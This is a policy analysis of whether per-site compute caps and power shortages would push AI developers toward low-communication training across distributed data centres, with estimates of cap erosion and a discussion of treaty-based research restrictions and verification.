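Both documents are promotional, and neither gives speed or quality figures for a model trained across the two sites. They are still good evidence of what a company short of power chooses to buy.

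Google has even more reason to link its sites, because its chips are more scattered. Epoch AI's data on large AI data centres include 13 Google sites operating at the end of May 2026. Together they held about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, but the largest held only about 310,000, compared with 760,000 at Meta's Prometheus site. Google's sites in New Albany, Columbus and Lancaster are close together in central Ohio and held about 520,000 in total, so a short fibre network could link them into a cluster larger than any single Google site.

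Google has also published most of the leading low-communication methods, which fits the idea that scattered sites encourage this research. But it may have scattered its sites for reasons unrelated to power, such as being near its users.

The training of Gemini 2.5 across several Google buildings is weak evidence that power shortages push firms to split training runs. Epoch suspects that the run used two to four buildings near one another, and its central estimate of the power they needed is about 40 MW. Several companies had single sites much larger than that. If the buildings shared one campus, a site cap might also count them as one facility. The other known case is Nvidia's test between two data centres 1,000 km apart. The distance was realistic, but Nvidia sells networking equipment, so it has its own reason to show that distant sites can work together.

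Companies that rent their computing power may find it harder to arrange dedicated fibre between sites. Epoch lists Anthropic as the user of three Amazon sites and of Colossus 1, which belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The four sites held about 1.35 million H100-equivalents at the end of May 2026. Linking them all with dedicated fibre would require cooperation between Amazon and SpaceXAI, and SpaceXAI develops rival models. A method that worked well over ordinary commercial links would be worth more to a company in that position than to Microsoft, which owns its network. Epoch's data don't show whether Anthropic trains any single model across these sites.

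### Companies still build the largest sites they can

Power shortages have not stopped single sites from growing. The computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, from about 100,000 H100-equivalents that September to 760,000 in May 2026. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives the power that the computing equipment at each site can draw. In November 2026 the largest were:

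- New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic, at about 1,037 MW
- SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, at about 946 MW
- OpenAI's Abilene site, at about 824 MW

These figures leave out cooling and other overheads, which would bring each site's total to about a gigawatt or more.

The sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) reached a gigawatt, or were due to, 1 to 3.6 years after construction began, while a large grid request takes 55 months (about 4.6 years) or more. Some companies start construction while they wait for a grid connection, and some generate their own power at first. The first stage of xAI's original Colossus site used off-grid power and later drew electricity from the grid.

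In 2025, Epoch regarded off-grid power as a stopgap and knew of no planned AI data centre that would generate more than a gigawatt of it. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (January 2026) reported that the largest proposals were for campuses of several gigawatts that would build and run their own off-grid supply. Many proposals are never built, but these show that a company short of grid power can generate its own on site instead of splitting its training between sites.

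Construction plans also fit Epoch's view that companies take as much power as they can get in one place and split their training only when they have no other option. Epoch tracks five sites whose builders plan between 1.5 and 2.3 GW of computing equipment by 2028. The largest, at 2,263 MW, is Fairwater Wisconsin, which belongs to Microsoft, even though Microsoft is also building a network to join its sites together. Google's sites are scattered, but it plans one at Goodnight in Texas that would hold about 2 million H100-equivalents by October 2027. Crusoe, a data-centre developer, has designed a 1.8 GW campus in Wyoming that could expand to 10 GW.

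A single site might be enough for the largest run of 2027. In November 2025 Epoch estimated that, if trends continued, the largest training run in two years could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. It later projected that a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, will hold 3.5 million by November 2027. But builders often run late. Epoch had expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, but its later data show 1.1 million from July. Companies also rarely devote a whole site to one run. Power shortages are therefore likely to force some companies, but not all, to split their runs.

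### Which limit is tighter?

When power and a legal cap both restrict the size of a site, only the tighter one matters, and loosening the other slightly would gain the firm nothing. Epoch projected that by June 2026 Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta would hold 740,000 H100-equivalents and the one in Wisconsin 450,000, or about 1.2 million together. A cap of 750,000 per site would leave both as they are and add nothing to Microsoft's reasons for linking them. Under a cap of 100,000, Microsoft would need 12 sites to hold the same total.

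Linking 12 sites is a harder research problem than linking two. In the larger models that Google tested, DiLoCo's quality penalty disappeared with two replicas but not with eight. If that pattern holds at full scale, a company that has to split training across two sites because of power shortages can use today's methods, even without fast fibre, and would have little reason to pay for better ones.

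A power shortage is also easier to get around than a legal cap. A company can wait for a connection, buy gas turbines, pay more for electricity or move to another state, and it will split its training across sites only if splitting costs less. A cap removes those alternatives, at least within the country that adopts it. Even a cap set at the size that power shortages now allow would therefore somewhat strengthen the incentive to split training.

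Expectations could further strengthen the incentive a cap creates. Companies may expect power to become easier to get as they build more power plants, and so see less value in research that will take years. But they might expect a legal cap to last or become stricter, as companies expected of the rules on CFCs.

### Who develops methods for slow links, and why?

Most researchers working on low-communication training are not trying to solve a power shortage. The table groups the main developers by likely motive, and its last column is a judgement.

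| Developer | Work | Main motive | Would it continue if power were plentiful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Fairwater fibre network | Too little power and land in one place | On a much smaller scale |
| Nvidia | Training test over 1,000 km | Showing that its equipment can link distant sites | Probably |
| Google DeepMind | DiLoCo and its successors | Surviving hardware failures, using older chips | Yes |
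| Meta | Research on decentralised training | Similar to Google's | Probably |
| Prime Intellect, Nous Research, Covenant AI | Training runs over the internet | Pooling machines that belong to other people | Yes |
| Pluralis Research | Splitting one model among small machines | Letting owners of ordinary graphics cards take part | Yes |

Epoch AI says a key motivation for Google's and Meta's research is fault tolerance and the reuse of older hardware. Neither depends on how far apart the chips are. A million chips break down about as often in one building as in ten, so even with unlimited power at one site, Google would want a method that keeps working when chips fail.

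Older chips give firms a similar reason to research low-communication training. Adding an old cluster to a synchronous run can waste much of a new cluster's speed, but replicas that merge only occasionally can run at different speeds. Companies replace their chips every few years, so this motive will remain however much power they have.

The start-ups are short of computing power rather than electricity. Epoch estimated that the world had about 15.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and that the largest single site held less than 2% of them. Some of the rest is idle at any time. The start-ups hope to combine enough of it to train models that none of them could afford to train on their own hardware. They have to use ordinary internet connections, which are thousands of times slower than Microsoft's fibre. Epoch calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 with standard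 methods would take about 5,000 years at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second.

Even these start-ups don't always choose scattered machines. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3, the larger successor to its two scattered runs, in a centralised setting. Epoch thinks leading AI companies are unlikely to train over the internet, because they can afford more efficient data centres.

The dates also suggest that power shortages did not start this research. Ryabinin and Gusev proposed training a model across volunteers' computers in 2020, and DiLoCo appeared in 2023, building on work from 2018. The world's largest AI site still had only about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024. The early work therefore came before companies were looking for several gigawatts in one location, although the shortage may have sped up later work.

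A count of papers by year would help to test that. Epoch reviewed more than 100 papers on decentralised training, but its article doesn't break them down by year, so the total doesn't show whether the research accelerated as power became scarce. Spending would be a better measure, but large companies don't usually publish what they spend on a particular line of research, and the cost of Microsoft's fibre doesn't indicate what Google spends on DiLoCo.

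### How fast is decentralised training growing?

Decentralised training runs have grown quickly from a very small base. Epoch estimates that the largest run at the end of 2025 used 600,000 times as much compute as the largest in 2020, and puts growth at about 20 times a year. Spread evenly over five years, that increase would be about 14 times a year, so the rate depends on the choice of runs and dates. The leading companies' largest runs grew about five times a year.

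The largest decentralised runs nevertheless used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. Epoch calculates that the decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. More recent growth looks slower. Covenant-72B, the largest as of March 2026, used about eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 had in late 2024. If compute had grown 20 times a year, it would have increased more than fiftyfold over those 16 months. Two runs are a small sample, but they give no reason to expect a faster catch-up.

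Epoch doubts that decentralised projects can find enough machines. The largest active network it identified, Covenant AI's Templar, did useful work at about 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. A single site at the example cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents would do nearly 70 times as much. Epoch used two earlier projects to estimate how far such networks might grow:

- Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, reached about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at its peak. In 100 days that would supply about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 4% of what one capped site could do.
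- Bitcoin miners own about $30 billion of equipment, and the same amount would pay for an AI site of about a gigawatt. That site could train a model with about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

On this basis, Epoch thinks decentralised networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, enough to sustain rapid growth for three to six years. The upper end depends on people having a financial reason to join, as Bitcoin miners do. Epoch concludes that these projects will not catch up with the leading companies this decade. The projects' growth shows that the research has support outside the large companies, but it is weak evidence of how quickly those companies will adopt the methods.

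### Which parts of the research does power pay for?

Power shortages already lead companies to spend money on fibre networks, the switches and software that run them, and synchronous training across two or more very large sites. A site cap would add little to this work unless it forced companies to link many more sites. Microsoft's spending is the best evidence, because the company says directly that it needed the power.

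Firms already have some reason to develop low-communication training among a few large sites. It would help a company that has several sites but no fast fibre between them, perhaps because it rents them from different owners. Google also has reason to develop it to cope with failures, whatever happens to the power supply. Neither reason clearly justifies a full-scale comparison with ordinary training, which might cost $1 billion or more for each of the two runs. A company would probably test the method gradually, on smaller models or on runs it needed anyway.

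Power shortages give firms almost no reason to learn how to train well across a hundred or more small sites. The grid can usually supply at least a few hundred megawatts to one place, so a company short of power doesn't need to build sites as small as 10 MW, which is roughly what a cap of 10,000 H100-equivalents would allow. Epoch says that using more than a thousand sites would bring minimal benefits, "except perhaps for concealing them".

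The start-ups work with many replicas, but each is small, and Google's tests with up to 16 replicas used models far smaller than its best ones. So far nobody has a strong reason to combine dozens of replicas that each use thousands of chips. A strict site cap would give the largest companies that reason.

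## Which caps would add most to the incentive, and how fast would they weaken?

A cap of a few thousand chips per site would add most to the incentive for research on low-communication training, if the law also limited the links between sites and still allowed very large runs. A cap of about 1 GW would add little to the incentive that power shortages already create. How quickly a cap weakened would depend more on how many sites companies could build than on research, because better methods can at most recover what a run loses by being split, while each new site adds compute.

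### Three sizes of cap

At the 200 kilowatts per rack in Epoch's design, 1 GW would run about 5,000 racks, or 900,000 H100-equivalents. The table uses that ratio.

| Cap on each site | H100-equivalents | Sites for a 1 GW run | Sites for a 10 GW run | Does power already limit sites to this size? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | 900,000 | 1 | 10 | In part |
| 100 MW | 90,000 | 10 | 100 | No |
| About 3.3 MW | 3,000 | 300 | 3,000 | No |

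A 1 GW cap would constrain some companies, since the largest sites have already reached about that size. According to newer Epoch AI data, the computing equipment at Colossus 2 alone totals 1,246 MW. OpenAI has also leased a 10 GW campus (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). But a company that wanted 10 GW would need only ten capped sites, and Epoch expects companies to divide clusters of that size anyway. The cap would mostly encourage companies to use fast fibre and merge a few enormous replicas.

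The law would also have to define a site. Epoch treats buildings as one data centre if they are near each other, usually within 10 km, and share an owner or operator. If a law counted every building separately, a company could put ten capped buildings on one campus and join them with short cables. Such a cap, whatever its size, would add almost no incentive to research low-communication training.

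A 100 MW cap would bind nearly every large developer. The 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks have a combined capacity of 20.4 GW including overheads, or about 206 MW each. Some companies would have less to change. Google, for example, could keep much of what it has, because seven of its 13 sites held fewer than 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of May 2026, according to Epoch AI.

Sites below 100 MW are also quick to build. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the build time for a gigawatt site at about two years. Giga Energy, a data-centre developer, expects to finish a 60 MW site in Hunt County, Texas, in under eight months (CNA's *Giga Energy signs $1 billion lease for Texas AI data center*). A company that ordered 17 such sites at once might reach a gigawatt sooner than one that built a single campus, if it could find enough crews, grid connections and chips.

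A 100 MW cap would give companies a reason to work on merging ten to a hundred large replicas, which nobody has tried. With good fibre between sites, a company could avoid using replicas, and the remaining work would be mostly engineering.

Epoch's fibre ring for a 10 GW run already fails at a cap of 10,000 H100-equivalents. At a cap of 3,000, the model might also be too large for one site's memory. At the 12 bytes per parameter used earlier, Epoch's 72-trillion-parameter model would need about 860,000 gigabytes during training, the memory of some 10,800 H100s, so a company would have to split every copy among at least four sites. That would give a large developer its first strong reason to adopt the model-splitting methods that Pluralis develops for volunteers. The developer would also have to keep hundreds or thousands of sites working together while some of them failed.

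### Fast links and legal large runs

Companies can cheaply link sites with fibre instead of researching low-communication training, so a cap rewards that research much more if the law also restricts links between sites. Companies will also want better methods only if large runs remain legal. The next table gives estimates of the most that a perfect linking method could save a company on one 1 GW run, which would cost about $1 billion for 100 days. The penalties for splitting the run follow Epoch's trend, a factor of 1.5 for each eightfold increase in replicas.

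| Other rules | 1 GW cap | 100 MW cap | 3,000-chip cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast links allowed, large runs legal | Nothing | About $50 million, plus any new fibre | Probably more than $50 million, since fibre suits hundreds of small sites badly |
| Only slow links allowed, large runs legal | Nothing | About $600 million | Up to $2 billion |
| Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP banned | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

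The $2 billion assumes that the company would train for three times as long rather than give up the run. Many companies would give it up, and the reward would then be the profit they had expected from it. The 1 GW column is empty because the run fits on one site. For a 10 GW run, a 1 GW cap would put the company in the ten-site position with ten times as much money at stake, though a power shortage would often have put it there already.

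Restricting links makes a cap stricter at first and raises the reward for getting around it about tenfold. But *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which considers capping the bandwidth between chips or fixing how many chips may communicate, concludes that the effect "may rapidly diminish" as distributed training improves. It recommends such limits only alongside rules on total compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a similar warning from Ramiah and colleagues, who point to research on spreading large training runs over links with a hundredth of the usual bandwidth.

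A limit on speed leaves a slow connection, which low-communication methods can use, so every improvement in those methods weakens the limit. Aguirre's list of permitted chips would block the connection altogether, so a company would gain nothing from sending less data.

A ban on large runs would remove most of the lawful demand for low-communication training. MIRI's draft treaty bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which a site with 3,000 H100-equivalents could reach in about six days, so no company would need to link sites to train the largest legal model. Google would still want methods that survive chip failures, and start-ups would still want to pool machines, but nobody would have a legal use for a method that joined 300 sites into one gigawatt cluster.

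A looser ban on large training runs would leave some demand for low-communication training if the site cap were low enough. Under Aguirre's example limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, one site could do the largest legal run in 100 days with about 190,000 H100-equivalents, which would need roughly 210 MW. Companies would have little reason to link sites for training if the site cap were above that size. If it were lower, every developer that wanted to train at the limit would have a use for better low-communication methods. Without a limit on runs, every company trying to build a leading model would want these methods, and demand would grow as runs got larger.

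### How fast would a cap weaken?

Under a cap, the useful compute a company can put into one training run is n × C × e, where n is the number of sites, C is the compute allowed at each, and e is the share of that compute that remains useful when the sites are linked. Ten sites of 90,000 H100-equivalents each, with e = 0.64, provide about 576,000 H100-equivalents of useful compute. Research on low-communication training can raise only e, which cannot exceed 1, so it could add at most another 324,000 here.

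Training runs grow so quickly that even a large gain in e is worth only about a year of growth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the same growth rate as Epoch, about 5 times a year for the most compute-intensive models. At that rate, removing a penalty of p is worth ln p / ln 5 years of growth. Removing a penalty of 1.5 is worth about 3 months, and removing a penalty of 6 is worth about 13.

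| Sites | Penalty on Epoch's trend | Growth of 5 times a year | Growth of 2.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.5 | 3 months | 5 months |
| 100 | 2.5 | 7 months | 12 months |
| 300 | 3.0 | 8 months | 15 months |
| 10,000 | 6.0 | 13 months | 23 months |

The last column is there because growth in training runs may slow. Epoch estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5 times a year. Training runs cannot keep growing twice that fast unless developers train for longer or give the largest runs a growing share of all chips. The penalties are also uncertain, because the careful measurements cover only small models and at most eight replicas.

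Adding sites has no comparable limit. A company that doubles its sites gets up to twice the compute, and it can keep doubling them while it has the money, chips and electricity. With fast fibre, synchronous training already achieves an e of about 0.95, so a perfect method would be worth only about 11 days of growth. The cap would be weak as soon as the company had built the sites, regardless of research progress.

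With slow links, the penalty rises as the company adds sites. If Epoch's trend held, a company that multiplied its sites by five every year would increase the useful compute of its runs only about 3.7 times a year. The cap would then slow the growth of training, in addition to causing a one-time delay. The company could compensate by adding sites, but it would need about 18 to do the useful work of ten, and the extra racks would cost about $12 billion. Successful research would cost far less. A research gain that a regulator would count as only three months of growth can therefore still be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to a company.

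A cap written in megawatts would also weaken without any research on linking, because C would rise as chips became more energy-efficient. Epoch's figures imply about 790 H100-equivalents per megawatt of computing equipment at New Carlisle and nearly 1,200 at Colossus 2, so the same power limit would allow about 50% more computing with Colossus 2's hardware. Legislators could avoid this by writing the cap in H100-equivalents.

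### Small sites that become usable

Low-communication research can also increase n, the number of sites that can usefully join a run, an important effect that the model leaves out. A site on an ordinary connection may be useless for synchronous training but quite useful with a method that needs less bandwidth. The limit on e does not determine how far research can increase n.

Epoch AI calculates that a 10 Gbit/s business internet connection can send the gradients of a 560-million-parameter model in just under a second. Streaming DiLoCo with 4-bit updates needs about 100 times less bandwidth than ordinary training, so the same connection could support training a model of roughly 56 billion parameters.

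Epoch AI also estimated how large a training run INTELLECT-1's links could have supported if Prime Intellect had used more of the known methods. Using lower-precision numbers and sending only a quarter of each update would allow a model 8 times larger, which would normally take about 64 times the compute to train. Sending data during training would allow another 4 times the compute. Together these would raise the largest practical run by a factor of 256, from 6 × 10²² FLOP to about 1.5 × 10²⁵. This is optimistic, because Epoch expects some of the methods to fail in combination, but it is far more than raising e could achieve.

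Developers without their own fibre would gain the most from low-communication training. Governments would lose some of their ability to monitor training runs, because a run would no longer need a few large, well-connected sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes the sceptics' strongest argument as being that governments could, within a decade, lose the ability to physically detect frontier training.

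In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, written for MIRI, Rahman (2026) warns that developers could use distributed training to escape registration and monitoring. He recommends countermeasures such as chip tracking and whistleblowing.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz are less worried. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, they argue that only about a dozen companies own data centres that could supply enough compute for a frontier model, even across several locations. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases. Cloud providers already record how much compute their customers use, and could share those records to prevent anyone from hiding a run by splitting it among providers. Heim and Pilz also doubt that anyone could build the sites in secret, since each would still be large and laying fibre between them would require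 visible construction.

Better low-communication methods weaken only part of that argument. They reduce the need for fibre and large sites, but a 1 GW run still takes about 900,000 H100-equivalents, or about $15 billion of racks at Epoch's price, which few companies can afford. The relaxed view is therefore more convincing for the largest runs. It supports a site cap less than a limit on total compute, because a known owner could still lawfully link its chips across sites.

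The worry is better founded for much smaller runs. Epoch notes that if enforcement relies on training taking place in large data centres, decentralised projects limit the scale of models that regulation can affect. An article in Transformer adds that a shift to reinforcement learning could remove the large facilities and fibre projects that make monitoring easy. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch, cautioned in the same article that nobody understood this kind of training well yet.

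### Would a cap slow the research itself?

A cap might slow research on linking sites if the experiments needed more computing power than the cap allowed. The best evidence on what experiments need is *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). Peter Barnett, who helped draft MIRI's treaty, listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and in DeepSeek-V3. He used the original paper on each innovation to estimate the total operations in its experiments and the speed of the hardware.

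Most of the innovations needed surprisingly little compute. Researchers could still have developed about half of them with either no more than eight H100s or no more operations than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow progress in algorithms dramatically.

His hypothetical caps are much stricter than a site cap because they limit all the compute a researcher may use, while a site cap leaves a company free to run experiments at every site it owns. But innovations are requiring more compute. Among those that needed a significant number of operations, the total grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and hardware speed grew by a factor of about 2.1. If that continued, the median innovation would need about 1,000 H100s in 2028 and would not exceed a cap of 3,000 until about 2029.

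Barnett left research on distributed training for future work, but the published runs suggest that it fits the pattern. INTELLECT-1 used at most 112 H100s. A single site of 3,000 H100-equivalents would need about three days to do as many operations as Covenant-72B's entire training run. Researchers can also test these methods across separate sites, since the methods are designed for that.

Low-communication research will probably need more compute than the typical innovation among Barnett's 36. Low-communication methods change the result of training, so researchers have to train models to completion to measure how much quality is lost. By contrast, a quarter of Barnett's innovations used a negligible number of operations, often because they do the same mathematics more efficiently. ZeRO, a method for spreading a model's training data structures over many chips, needed hardware equal to about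 50 H100s but no long training run.

Barnett also counted only the experiments in the original papers, leaving out most later tests at scale, along with failed experiments and unpublished work at companies such as Google. Low-communication training lacks tests at scale, and a cap would make them harder by restricting the ordinary run needed for comparison. Under a 100 MW cap, a company could not do an ordinary run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP at a single site in 100 days. It would have to do the comparison run across sites linked by fast fibre, or extrapolate from smaller runs. A cap might therefore delay proof that a method works at the largest scale while doing little to slow the invention of new methods.

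AI systems that do research could reduce the delay. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) discusses whether automated researchers would speed up work on AI software or run short of compute for experiments. Some innovations help much more in large training runs than in small ones, which suggests that a shortage of compute would slow their research. Epoch calls that argument suggestive but its evidence shaky, and thinks automated researchers might find ways around the shortage.

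In low-communication research, finding a better way to compress updates takes many small experiments, so cheap automated researchers would help a great deal. Learning how a hundred huge replicas behave takes a few experiments that each use a lot of compute. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that, for AI research, companies be allowed to use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. Unlike a site cap, that would slow automated work of both kinds.

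### Better algorithms weaken every limit on compute

Companies can also train a better model with the same compute by improving the algorithms or the data. This progress would weaken a site cap even if nobody linked any sites. Barnett uses an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about 3 each year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example at the same rate, in which a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would take about 1,000 in 2024.

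After two years of such progress, a 100-day run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at one capped site would produce a model as capable as one that needed 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP when the cap began. That is nearly the gain from linking ten sites with no loss. Removing a penalty of 1.5 is worth about 4 months of general progress, and removing a penalty of 6 is worth about 20 months.

The factor of 3 is uncertain, partly because researchers measure different things:

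- *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* puts progress at about 1.6 times a year for models of a fixed size trained on fixed data.
- *The Price of Progress* (2025) arrives at about 3 times a year from the falling price of running open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.
- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds anything from 1 to 50 times a year within three families of models, and about 9 times a year for the models with the best algorithms.
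- Epoch's best guess is 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. It includes post-training.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly developers can match a capability that someone else has already reached.

At the lowest of these estimates, 1.6 times a year, two years of progress would make a capped site only about 2.6 times as effective, and removing a 1.5-fold penalty for linking sites would be worth 10 months of progress. At 10 times a year, removing it would be worth about two months. Epoch warns that much of the measured progress may come from better data rather than better algorithms, but a site cap would not restrict work on data either.

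Limits on total compute might slow this general progress more than Barnett's results suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) trained old and new kinds of language model at several small scales and found that the gains grew with compute. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the improvement over a decade might be only about 20-fold, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for large models. The experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the conclusion about large models depends on a long extrapolation. If that extrapolation is right, developers need large runs to benefit fully from better algorithms, and a ban on large runs would also limit those gains. A site cap would do so only while the sites could not work together.

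Research on linking sites would also compete for researchers with work on general training improvements. A better training algorithm makes every run cheaper, including runs that fit on one site, and stays useful if the government repeals the cap. A better way to merge replicas mostly helps runs that are too large for one site. Few runs would be that large under a 1 GW cap, so companies would probably put their extra effort into algorithms and data. Under a cap of 3,000 chips with slow links, almost every large run would be split, and companies would have much more reason to assign those researchers to linking.

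## Could an agreement restrain the research it provokes?

Governments that cap compute at each site could try to hold back research on linking sites, either by forbidding the work or by making its results less useful. They could probably stop large companies from testing and using new methods at full scale. They would have much less control over small experiments, and almost none over methods that researchers have already published.

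MIRI's draft treaty is the most detailed model for such rules, although it would register and inspect large clusters instead of capping sites. It would restrict research directly and limit which training methods developers may use.

### Banning the research

Article VIII of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would restrict research that would bring superintelligence materially closer or make the treaty harder to verify. One of the four kinds it lists is distributed or decentralised training that would let someone develop superintelligence outside monitored facilities. The others are better training methods for general-purpose AI, better AI chips and better ways of making them. Research on narrow uses, such as medical diagnosis, would stay unrestricted.

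Under the draft treaty, a division of the technical body would decide which of two classes each restricted research method belongs in. Researchers could continue "controlled" research, but their governments would have to monitor it and let the division review it. Governments would have to stop "prohibited" research and could not fund, host, teach or publish it.

Low-communication training would be hard to restrict because it has benefits besides linking distant sites. Decoupled DiLoCo can link such sites, but it also keeps training going when chips fail inside a single monitored building. Kryś and colleagues argue that owners of private data, such as recordings from cars, could help train a model without handing the data to a central company, and that collectively owned models could keep power from concentrating in a few firms. The controlled class would let Google continue its work under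 supervision, but it would suit the start-ups less well because they want to train on machines that nobody supervises centrally.

A ban does not change the value of a better method. Under a 100 MW cap with only slow links, a perfect linking method could still save a company about $600 million on one run, and the company would weigh that against the penalty and the chance of detection. Scher (2026), one of the drafters, informally estimates in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that criminalising frontier AI research would cut total effort to 1–10% of its earlier level. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on credible enforcement.

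MIRI's ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would also make its research ban easier to enforce, because companies would have little lawful use for a better method of linking sites. A country that combined the research ban with a site cap but left large runs legal would need stronger enforcement to get the same result.

### Checking that researchers comply

Under Article IX, each country would have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punishes violations. The treaty's technical body could then use three kinds of check:

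- The United States and China would interview people who have worked on restricted topics or who work on something close to them. The researcher's own government could observe, to prevent misconduct.
- Monitors would keep track of where these people work. Scher and colleagues compare this to the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs.
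- Auditors from the United States and China would work inside high-risk organisations, such as former AI developers.

These checks are practical only if there are few people to watch. The drafters estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Low-communication training is a much smaller field. Its main developers are a few large companies and start-ups that publish their work, and Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the most prominent start-ups had raised about $145 million in total.

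Small experiments would be the hardest research for an agreement to restrain. Scher describes clusters of about eight H100s as "effectively undetectable", and Barnett found that about half of the innovations he studied needed no more than that. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a researcher who wants to improve the best models eventually needs far more chips, which are easier to find. A site cap would most encourage large-scale tests with very large replicas. Only a few companies could run these tests, and inspectors would know all of them.

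AI systems that do research are easy to copy and harder to find than people, and a secret project that had them would no longer need to recruit experts. But monitoring these systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

Scher lists 28 ways of checking compliance. He expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be best at finding secret projects, and automated code review to be best for checking organisations that have declared themselves. Whistleblower schemes would be easy to set up. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Most methods for checking what chips are doing need more research before they can be used. Scher is uncertain how easily countries could verify a research ban.

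### Approving methods for large runs

MIRI's draft also has a list of approved training techniques. Anyone planning a run above 10²² FLOP would have to submit the code, the data and an estimate of the compute. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China would check that the code used only techniques on the list. Either country could refuse approval.

The draft's definition of training methods includes "parallelism strategies", meaning ways of dividing the work among chips, so the list would presumably cover low-communication training. The threshold is low enough that INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B both exceeded it.

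Unlike a research ban, the list reduces the reward for successful research. A company that secretly found a better way to link its sites could not use it for a large run until the technical body approved it, so the discovery would be worth little to a company whose chips are all in declared facilities. Scher considers this kind of review especially valuable against secret projects as well, because a project that tested its ideas on a few hidden chips would want a large monitored cluster to apply them. Review cannot stop anyone from applying a new method entirely on hidden chips.

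Legislators could adapt the list to a site cap by approving low-communication methods within one site but not between sites. Google could then use them to cope with broken chips, and companies would have little reason to develop them to get around the cap. The restriction would still rule out large projects that train on private data in several places, unless the technical body made exceptions. The list would also give two governments a veto over the techniques a whole industry uses, and inspectors would see code companies regard as valuable secrets.

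### Free speech and the cost to science

The drafters call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they accept it because better algorithms would otherwise weaken limits on chips even if every country obeyed them.

In the United States, a ban on publishing would face a serious constitutional challenge. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, call a rule classifying AI research a "classic prior restraint", a rule that stops speech before it happens. Courts presume such rules unconstitutional unless the government shows that publication poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. The government probably could not show this for a paper on compressing updates, since a reader would need thousands of chips to do anything dangerous with it.

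The courts have not settled how far this protection extends to software. In 1996, a federal district court treated an encryption program's source code as speech in *Bernstein v. United States*. *Restricting Dangerous Research*, a review written for a 2025 research fellowship, calls the case an important precedent, but Mark and Scher note that it does not bind other courts. They expect a system that requires approval before training to have a better chance of surviving in court. The approved list therefore seems legally safer than a ban on papers, because it restricts what a company does with its chips.

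Scher warns that governments could use some of the checks for political repression or excessive surveillance, and that clumsy rules could damage research the treaty allows. Interviews and employment tracking would also affect people who had done nothing wrong.

### How well have secrecy and self-restraint held?

The drafters cite both laws and voluntary agreements as precedents for restricting research. The table shows how three of these precedents and two similar cases turned out, based mostly on *Restricting Dangerous Research* and Mark and Scher.

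| Restraint | What it covered | How well it held |
|---|---|---|
| Physicists' self-censorship, from 1940 | Papers that could help to build an atomic bomb | Well, for some crucial results |
| US Atomic Energy Act, 1946 | Design and production of nuclear weapons | Partly: the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and nine states now have them, but no non-state group is known to |
| US export controls on cryptography, 1954 to 2000 | Encryption technology going abroad | Badly, once researchers published new methods in the 1970s and programmers released software online |
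| Pause on recombinant DNA and the Asilomar conference, 1974–75 | Genetic engineering experiments | It reduced the research, but Soviet scientists continued |
| Pause on H5N1 bird flu experiments, 2012 | Research on how the virus might spread among mammals | Researchers planned 60 days and kept it for about a year |

Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapons is "Restricted Data" from the moment someone thinks of it, even in a private laboratory, unless the government releases it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether this is constitutional. It might have done so after the government tried to stop *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb in 1979, but the government dropped the case.

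According to *Restricting Dangerous Research*, nuclear secrecy had three advantages. A single design could save a rival years of work, officials could easily recognise dangerous information, and a weapon also needed rare materials and large plants. Secrecy about low-communication training would lack the first advantage, because DiLoCo, DeMo and SparseLoCo are alternative ways to save bandwidth, and withholding one would leave the others available. It would mostly lack the second, because the same method can help a training run tolerate broken chips or span distant sites. It would have something like the third, because a frontier run still needs a huge number of chips.

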